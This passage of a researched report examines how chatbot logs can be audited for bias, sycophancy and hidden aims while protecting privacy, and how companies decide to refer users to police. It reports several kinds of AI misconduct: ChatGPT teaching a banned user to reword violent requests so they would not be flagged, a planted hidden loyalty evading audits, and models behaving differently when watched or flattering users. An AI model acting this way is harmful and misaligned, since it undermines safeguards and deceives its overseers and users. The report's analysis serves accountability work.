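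The 0.01% rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, as OpenAI acknowledges. It would amount to 1% of political responses if 1% of all responses concerned politics, and 10% if only 0.1% did. OpenAI doesn't publish the share of responses that concern politics. It also excluded behaviour tied to web search from the evaluation, although a political lean could enter there, for example through the choice of sources.

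The more serious limitation for detecting a hidden aim is that the estimate doesn't give the direction of the bias. If 600 of 10,000 political answers are biased, the rate is 6% whether all 600 lean the same way, which would be a strong overall push, or half lean left and half lean right, which would be none. In OpenAI's separate test, with about 500 written prompts, emotionally charged questions drew out the most bias. Some of that bias amplified the user's own slant, which is closer to sycophancy than to a hidden aim, because a chatbot with a political aim would lean the same way whoever was asking.

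Users may also perceive a slant that a company's judge does not flag. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, which covers all traffic, because the people in the study were judging political answers. People may also perceive a slant that nobody intended.

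Model judges can disagree about political answers too. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 rated some pairs of answers as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A chatbot could favour one party this way, by writing a full speech for its supporters and giving its opponents polite generalities. The auditor should have the judge check whether each side received what it asked for, as well as whether the tone was fair.

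Anthropic has taken a more open-ended approach that doesn't require the auditor to suspect a particular aim. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, took a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts. Claude models then identified 3,307 values expressed in the replies. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in about 23% of conversations.

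A few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were clearly unwanted, and most of these appeared in about 0.01% of conversations. The researchers used them to find possible jailbreaks, in which users get around a chatbot's safeguards, so the behaviour probably came from users' efforts rather than from an aim hidden in Claude. The result is still useful because it shows that this kind of audit can find behaviour that nobody had specified in advance.

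Commercial steering would be harder to find this way. A reply that recommends a paid app and leaves out the free one could easily be labeled "helpfulness", because the label doesn't show who benefits. The study also didn't record whether Claude or the user introduced a value first, which would help distinguish pushing an idea from agreeing with one. For privacy, it excluded patterns that appeared in only a few conversations, so it couldn't show a push on a handful of people. Its main sample came from a single week, which was too short to show a gradual change.

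### What would show intent

Even a large and well-measured lean doesn't prove intent, because it may have arisen in training without anyone ordering it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully reveal the values behind them. An auditor needs other records to establish intent.

The system prompt is usually the best place to start. An instruction to recommend the app whenever possible would establish that someone wanted the chatbot to promote it, and the prompt's change history might show who added the instruction and when. The instruction wouldn't establish that the aim was covert, because the business might have told its customers about it. The auditor would have to check what users could see, including labels outside the conversation text.

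If the prompt contains no instruction to promote someone's aims, the auditor would need to check the training data and reward signals. Training examples that consistently praised one app would be hard to explain as an accident, but a reward for high user ratings might have produced the same bias unintentionally. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who examined only a model's outputs mostly missed a loyalty planted in it, though they did somewhat better when they knew whose interests to look for. A review of the training data could find it. A model may also behave differently when there are signs that someone will review its answers.

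Contracts and internal messages can connect a chatbot's bias to whoever benefits from it. If the chatbot began recommending an app more often on the day the app's maker started paying commission, the timing would be much more informative than the increase alone. Messages might also show that nobody planned the bias but that staff noticed it, saw that it brought in money, and chose to leave it in place. A dated audit report could matter even if it proved nothing about the original motive, because the company could no longer claim that it didn't know about the bias.

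## Can logs be audited without exposing the people in them?

An auditor can publish how often a chatbot flatters or pressures people without revealing much about any of them. Protecting people during the audit is harder, because the most important patterns often appear only when the auditor links one person's conversations, and linked conversations can identify someone who never gives a name. Suppose the woman whose chatbot helped her cut off her family mentions in one chat that she lives in a town of 20,000 people, in another that she is a nurse, and in a third that she has twins. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 100 has twins, about two people probably fit all three descriptions.

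Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't have detected what happened to this woman. They analysed their sample with Clio, which Anthropic built so its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their chats.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as its topic and language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
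2. A second model converts each topic description into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It picks a set of central points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
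5. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. This includes details that could identify a small organisation or place, such as a business with 15 staff.

If a user writes that her husband Tom, a vet in a small village, checks her phone, the first step might summarise this as "user asks whether a partner's behaviour is controlling". An analyst would see a group with a similar title, the number of conversations in it, and figures such as their average length, but not Tom, the village, the account or the conversation itself.

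Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by topic, but not that it can recognise flattery. Clio is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

The minimum group sizes protect people by removing unusual cases, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to see. A system like Clio would have discarded Allan Brooks's conversations unless enough other people had similar ones. If they had, the summary might have mentioned people who believed they had made mathematical discoveries, but it wouldn't have shown how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks over three weeks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

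Privacy rules also make it harder to check the model judge. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission, which is probably why their human check used conversations that people had submitted as feedback. If people can't read a random sample of ordinary conversations, they can't directly measure the judge's error rate on such conversations.

Anthropic relaxes Clio's protections when it looks for users who break its rules. These safety runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, they found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Sharma and colleagues couldn't link a person's conversations to study harm to users. Because Anthropic can trace accounts to investigate misuse, that limit is at least partly a matter of policy.

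### Do the summaries leak?

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Each summary covers many conversations, so the test checked far fewer than 5,000 summaries. If there were 100, finding no leaks would still be compatible with leaks in up to about 3% of summaries. The test also looked only for accidental leaks, not those an attacker might cause.

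*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attacker already knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data. The attacker could infer the person's illness from the summaries in up to about two-thirds of cases, and these inferences were almost always correct. The model that checks summaries for private information missed serious leaks.

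The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations. An attacker might have to plant millions of conversations for it to work against the real system. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot programme that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and reported that a third-party privacy audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations, and that publishing summaries gives such attackers a reason to try.

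Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop an alternative to Clio, so he has a stake in the comparison. But the experiment shows that instructing models to omit private details doesn't guarantee that they will. An auditor who publishes only rates, such as the share of conversations with sycophancy, avoids much of this risk because a rate contains no text that could include those details.

### A mathematical guarantee and its cost

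Differential privacy means that adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any published result only by a limited amount. If x and x′ are two sets of logs that differ by one conversation, M is the method of analysis and E is any set of possible results, then:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including one conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise to their results.

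*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbot logs. It groups conversations around central points calculated with added noise, adds noise to the group sizes, and skips groups that seem too small. For each conversation in a sample from each group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common words. Another model then writes the summary from those words alone, so a name can get into the summary only if it is on the list.

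The researchers tested Urania on the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. It adds up the ε of each step, as differential privacy allows, and ignores δ:

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
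| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 148 | 8% |

The third column gives worst cases, and actual leaks may be far smaller. But the guarantee is very weak at the settings that preserve most topics. At the strictest setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that Urania systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

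Language models preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when the auditor wants a number instead of a description. Suppose a chatbot confirmed the delusions of 760 people in a sample of a million users. With an ε of 1, the noise added for privacy would typically change that count by only one or two, while chance in drawing the sample would typically change it by about 28.

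The auditor should count users rather than conversations for this purpose, because each person then adds at most one to the count, however long their history is. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting a person's whole history as an open problem. If one person could add up to 100 conversations to a count, the auditor would need 100 times as much noise to hide that person's contribution. The typical error would then be about 140, nearly a fifth of a count of 760.

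A model could therefore read each person's linked conversations, answer a yes-or-no question such as whether the flattery increased, and pass on only the answer. The auditor would publish the noisy total. Google already does something similar with single conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyzes how people use Google's models to make and edit images. The researchers ask multiple-choice questions about each conversation and release differentially private totals. An auditor could write a rubric as a set of such questions.

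Differential privacy protects only what the auditor publishes. The company still has the original logs, which its staff, a hacker, a court or a new owner might read.

### Asking permission

A company can let human reviewers read only the conversations that users submit through a feedback button. This gives the auditor some form of permission, but these conversations are a biased sample.

When users donate their chat histories, researchers have consent to link each person's conversations, but donors differ from other users. A donor also can't consent for a sister, husband or colleague whose secrets appear in the chats. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but a nurse with twins could still be identified by her job and family details unless those are removed too. Removing too much, however, destroys evidence. If the software deletes every diagnosis and drug name, a reader can't tell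 whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice about medication.

Users could instead run an audit on their own devices. Character.AI lets people request a copy of their data, according to Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy*. A program on the user's laptop could read the whole history and send the auditor a single yes or no. It could also give the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, so that nobody could be sure whether any one person's answer was true.

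The auditor could correct for these deliberate errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using a recall and specificity of 75%. But the noise would make rare behaviour hard to measure. If 1% of 10,000 users were affected, the estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.9 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would require about 760,000 users. People who believe a chatbot that calls them a genius are also unlikely to install a program that looks for flattery. Small models that run on a laptop may classify logs inaccurately, and sending the log to a better model would give another company a copy.

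### Restricting access and deleting early

In a secure research room, approved researchers can read logs but can't take copies away. The room can hold a random sample, which avoids the bias of donated data. But the work is slow, few people can take part, and someone has to check every result before it leaves the room. Strangers also still read users' conversations, perhaps without the users' knowledge.

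Deleting logs early protects people from all of these readers, but it limits what an auditor can learn. OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) adds that the company never stores prompts or answers for business customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement. If a companion app had such an agreement, OpenAI would have no record of how the app treated its users, although the app's owner might.

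A company could delete the conversation text after a month and keep only the judge's labels. It could then track the rate of a behaviour for years, but couldn't rescore old conversations with a new rubric or judge.

### Data-protection law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company needs a specific legal justification to process it, such as the person's explicit consent. Conversations about distress or relationships contain a lot of this information, so the logs that matter most for auditing how chatbots treat vulnerable users are among the hardest to use lawfully.

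Under the GDPR, a company that collected a chat to answer a question also needs a further legal basis to reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if the researchers take suitable precautions, but a company's private review of its product may not qualify as research. The law doesn't apply to truly anonymous totals, but it still covers logs in which the company has replaced names with codes, at least while the company can reverse the codes.

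An audit can create sensitive information as well as use it. If a model judge labels an account "possible psychosis", that label is probably health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis and the judge was wrong. An auditor who needs only the total number of flagged accounts can avoid this risk by not storing labels with account identifiers.

### Court orders over ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can force a company to keep chats it promised to delete. In the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate all output log data", according to OpenAI's formal objection to the order, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). OpenAI had to keep chats that people had deleted, although the order didn't cover its Enterprise and Edu services or customers with Zero Data Retention.

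The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep preserving logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve logs from accounts associated with a list of websites.

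OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the stored data, and that it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. The data dates from April to September 2025, so it probably includes deleted chats from the months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Storing these chats put users at some risk, but OpenAI can't use the chats to study sycophancy.

When the publishers demanded a sample of 20 million logs, OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved their work. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, rejected this because the other logs could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). An auditor also needs unflagged conversations, because they may contain relevant evidence.

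District judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order adequately protected them. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has since complied, using access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. It adds that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case.

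The parties are still disputing the evidence. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly concealing datasets and logs (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). They also claim that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). OpenAI opposed the request in August and denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

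### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Logs can also outlast the company that collected them. The companion-app company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the sale includes the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats are linked to users' profiles and internet addresses. The company had said in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

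The only publicly known bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Xataka's *Character AI está en quiebra* reports that the company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, and identifies its backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. The cash offer for the whole platform works out to less than 50 cents per US account.

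The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the sale terms, or at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They cite state privacy laws and a federal law protecting children under 13. Townhall's *Data Privacy Nightmare* (2026) quotes their argument that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. Character.AI says its privacy practices are unchanged, but this doesn't settle what a new owner could do.

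The auction was due on 1 December. Inc. Russia reported that the court would consider approving the sale on 3 or 4 December, while Townhall gave the dates as 7 or 8 December. Such sales can carry conditions. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its customers' data in 2025, the buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, according to Inc. Russia.

The Character.AI sale also includes risk scores that the company assigned to users it flagged. A company might create such scores to protect vulnerable people, but a buyer could use them to find people who are easy to exploit. Any auditor who labels individual accounts creates a similar list. Destroying all of Character.AI's logs would remove that danger but could also destroy evidence of how the chatbots treated children.

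### Consent and the cost of not looking

Critics of log audits can reasonably object that users never agreed to be studied. Judge Stein was right that users sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, but they did so to get replies. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated, anonymised conversations, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to have considered that clause before typing. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust in the company. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had kept from her family and therapist, and people like her might confide in nobody if they thought a company was studying their chats.

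The case for auditing is that harm continues even if a company doesn't look for it. Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release can't anticipate everything that happens in real use. Refusing an audit also does little for users' privacy if the company still keeps the logs and searches them for misuse by users, without checking the chatbot's conduct. Some users want the company to examine their logs, as Brooks did when he offered OpenAI his transcripts.

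Linking and reading people's histories needs a stronger justification than publishing totals, and the two sides disagree about it more. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to link and read their histories, then compare the volunteers with anonymous totals from all users. For example, if the chatbot were sycophantic in 12% of the volunteers' conversations but 9% of everyone's, the linked histories would probably overstate the problem.

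## When should a finding lead to action about a user?

Most findings of a log audit should lead the company to change the chatbot. Taking action about a particular user needs much stronger evidence, because a statistical correction can remove false alarms from a count but can't undo a mistaken police visit.

### How a count becomes a list of names

To estimate how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI had to identify conversations with such signs, though it needed only the total for publication. If a company also stored an account identifier with each flagged conversation, it would have a list of people who may be suicidal. At ChatGPT's scale, that list would include more than a million people in a single week.

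A company can end up with files on individual users through a series of reasonable requests, even if nobody planned to watch them. Suppose auditors link users' conversations to find out whether a chatbot deepens delusions over several weeks. The support team asks for a list of the 50 worst cases so that it can offer help. The security team then asks whether any of the 50 has mentioned a weapon. A year later, the police arrive with a court order for the whole list.

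### Responses in order of intrusion

A company can respond to a worrying pattern in several ways, and OpenAI has used or announced all of these:

| Response | Who learns about the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Nobody | Training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic |
| Change the reply | Nobody, though software uses the person's earlier chats | More caution after warning signs in recent chats |
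| Show help | Nobody | A local crisis helpline |
| Human review | Company reviewers | Reading a flagged conversation in context |
| Restrict the account | Usually only the company | Ending a chat, or pausing or banning the account |
| Tell a parent or trusted contact | Someone close to the user | A short alert without a transcript |
| Refer to police | Police, and possibly courts and the press | A report to the FBI |

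If an audit finds sycophancy or hidden aims, changing the model is usually enough. If a chatbot praises bad business plans, its maker can retrain it without finding out whose plans they were. But a change for everyone can make the chatbot less useful to harmless users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians will get less detail, but OpenAI doesn't have to work out which users are dangerous.

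The order is approximate. A user may mind losing an account more than having a stranger read one conversation. After a ban, the company can also no longer monitor the user through that account, so it may not notice if the danger grows.

A company could also contact a user whom its chatbot has misled. Allan Brooks would have benefited from a message explaining that ChatGPT had not reported his conversation to anyone. The company would have had to identify him to send it, but it would have done so to help him, and he could have ignored the message. Clinicians should help write such messages, because someone who believes in a conspiracy might take an unexpected correction as proof of it.

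### What OpenAI tells people to expect

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers who could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT.

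There is good reason to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk. A potential victim usually doesn't know about the threat and so can't take precautions, while a suicidal person can be offered help directly, and a police visit may harm them. The distinction is less useful when someone plans to kill another person and then themselves.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. By then the company had loosened its criteria for contacting them and no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It had also introduced alerts for parents who link their account to a teenager's. OpenAI may alert these parents if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, since July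 2026 the alerts have also covered teenagers whose accounts OpenAI deactivates for breaking its rules on violence.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose someone for OpenAI to alert about self-harm. The chosen person must accept the role. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then aim to check the case within an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, but no details of the chat.

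Letting users nominate a contact is a much better basis for breaking a confidence than a privacy policy clause, because the user has picked the person and can remove them at any time. But it won't help isolated people who have nobody to nominate. Alerts can also fail. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tested more than a dozen teen accounts, found that parents often got alerts late or not at all, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active.

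In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed to be fixating on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened repeatedly. It also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of the year. The two figures count different things, but they suggest that OpenAI now refers a substantial number of cases to the police on its own initiative.

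### Tumbler Ridge

The loosened criteria drew public attention after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found that the account had violated the company's rules, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

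Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI said that in such decisions it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

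A referral may or may not have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or it might have added little to what they knew. The attack came long after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right in June that violence wasn't imminent. If so, the weakness was in the test, which gave the company no option between banning an account and calling the police about an emergency.

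After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite its system for detecting people who return after a ban. The contents of that account became public only in September, when the magazine Mother Jones published a report by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of her chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban. It explained why OpenAI had flagged her and advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". When ChatGPT refused to describe an attack on a college campus, she added the word "hypothetically" and it complied.

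OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including one about whether its systems ever flagged the second account, so his account of the case rests on his own reading of the chats and on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the case involves a serious failure by the chatbot as well as a disputed decision about a user. An auditor could measure how often ChatGPT teaches people to evade its safeguards, and OpenAI could fix the problem, without identifying anyone.

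### What governments asked for

The Canadian government summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Ministers asked for concrete changes and a direct point of contact for Canadian police. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised the contact, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use. She added that the company would have referred the account it banned in June under the looser criteria.

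OpenAI had changed those criteria "several months" before the letter. Global News asked for the exact date but reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that it got no answer. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the company had time to apply the new test to old cases before February.

The AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for carrying out the promises, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press'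 *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

Besides OpenAI's policies, the province's privacy commissioner asked for records of what ChatGPT had said to Van Rootselaar, because the office is investigating whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced her behaviour. OpenAI didn't provide the records, and in October it asked a court to review the office's order to hand them over, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Of all these requests, this is the closest to a log audit, because it concerns the chatbot's conduct rather than the user's.

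The New York Times (2026) reported that families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more in September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account. Companies facing such suits have a strong incentive to refer more people to the police, because a missed attacker can lead to dozens of claims, while someone who receives an unnecessary police visit may never learn why the police came.

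### Two referrals and their costs

A case in Florida shows how a referral can help. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. When local police visited her, she had screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent since the break-up. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

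Some of what the man told ChatGPT may have been false, so the police needed to check it against what he had done to the woman, and they were able to. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

A referral in Brazil is harder to judge. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026 after OpenAI passed his messages to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. Over about two months, he had told ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack others and then kill himself. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his home, and the officer in charge said the search had confirmed everything the platform reported. The farmer denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody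 and was released after delays in the investigation. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, according to the BBC's Turkish-language report, *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*.

Nobody has shown that this referral was a mistake, and it may have saved a child. But, as Rijo points out, OpenAI links to a report of the case to support its claim that referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", even though investigators hadn't yet established whether there was a plot. A man can lose nearly two months of freedom before investigators determine whether he was plotting violence.

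In both cases, police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A Brazilian criminal lawyer quoted in Yeniçağ's *Oğlunun canına kıyacaktı* argued that the whole conversation would help show whether the chatbot merely answered the farmer or influenced the conversation's direction. A sycophantic chatbot might turn an angry remark into a detailed plan by asking helpful questions. A police officer who reads only the user's messages would attribute the whole plan to the user.

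### Therapists and the duty to warn

Supporters of referral often compare chatbots with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a student who told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Supporters argue that a chatbot company that reads a credible threat and tells no one also leaves the victim unprotected, regardless of who the user thought would read the message.

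The comparison with therapists is limited because a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can try treatment before calling anyone, whereas a company's reviewer has a transcript from a stranger who may be writing a novel or testing the chatbot. The therapist's duty to warn is also an exception to a strong rule of confidentiality. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* notes that chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection of, for example, exchanges between lawyers and clients. A similar duty for chatbot companies would therefore expose users to being reported without giving them the confidentiality that patients normally have.

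Warning the police may not be enough either. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go because he seemed rational, but nobody warned the woman. If a chatbot company knows who the target is, it should at least make sure the police know too.

### False alarms and lost candour

If one in a million of a chatbot's billion users were planning an attack, there would be 1,000 attackers. A classifier that correctly cleared 99.9% of harmless users would flag about a million harmless people, along with at most those 1,000 attackers. Human reviewers would have to reject nearly all of these flags.

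An unexpected visit from armed officers can itself endanger a person in crisis. Someone who believes that the authorities are spying on him will see officers arrive because of something he typed in private. If the chatbot had encouraged that belief, the company would have contributed to the delusion and then supplied apparent evidence for it.

Fear of such a visit may also stop people from confiding. The AZB mentions an Australian study that found children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. A child who expects the chatbot to tell her parents might say nothing, especially if one of them is the abuser. When fear keeps these users silent, the company also loses the chance to show them a helpline.

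An audit could look for signs that referrals make people more guarded by comparing how often they disclose suicidal thoughts before and after a widely reported referral. A drop wouldn't prove this, because fewer people might be in distress. The auditor could also compare countries where the news was widely covered with those where it wasn't. People who left for another chatbot would still be missing from the logs.

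Dangerous users also have more reason than others to learn how to avoid detection. If Follman's account is right, Van Rootselaar learned this from ChatGPT. A stricter system may therefore catch more people who speak carelessly and still miss some dangerous users who have learned what not to say.

### Unequal effects and the policing of beliefs

False alarms are unlikely to affect all groups of users equally. A classifier may misclassify slang, a dialect or a language that was rare in its training data, and people with psychosis or intrusive thoughts may write alarming sentences without meaning to hurt anyone. Suppose that people with these conditions are 1% of users and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. They would make up about 9% of the people wrongly flagged.

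The auditor would need to know users' diagnoses or ethnicity to measure these differences directly, and collecting that information creates a new risk. A safer check would use consenting volunteers, or written test conversations that differ only in dialect or in a mentioned diagnosis.

The consequences of a referral to police also depend on the user and the country. A police visit may only embarrass one person but lead to another's deportation. A threat that a careful police force would investigate quietly could get the user beaten in another country. OpenAI hasn't said which countries received its referrals.

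Users' beliefs need particular protection. An auditor may reasonably use a rubric that labels some ideas delusional or extreme, to check whether the chatbot endorsed them uncritically. But suppose a woman writes that her government is reading her messages. She may be ill, or she may be a dissident who is right. Wrongly counting her belief as a delusion in an audit raises a published rate very slightly, but if a company stores that label on her account or passes it to the authorities, it could help the government she is afraid of.

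A company should therefore report people only if they state an intention to hurt someone or take a step towards it, and never for a belief alone. OpenAI plans to end chats that fixate on violence, but a person can dwell on violence without believing in it or planning it, as survivors of attacks and crime novelists do. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious. Undefined signs are tolerable when they only affect the tone of a reply, but they are a poor basis for pausing an account.

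### Which safeguards would work?

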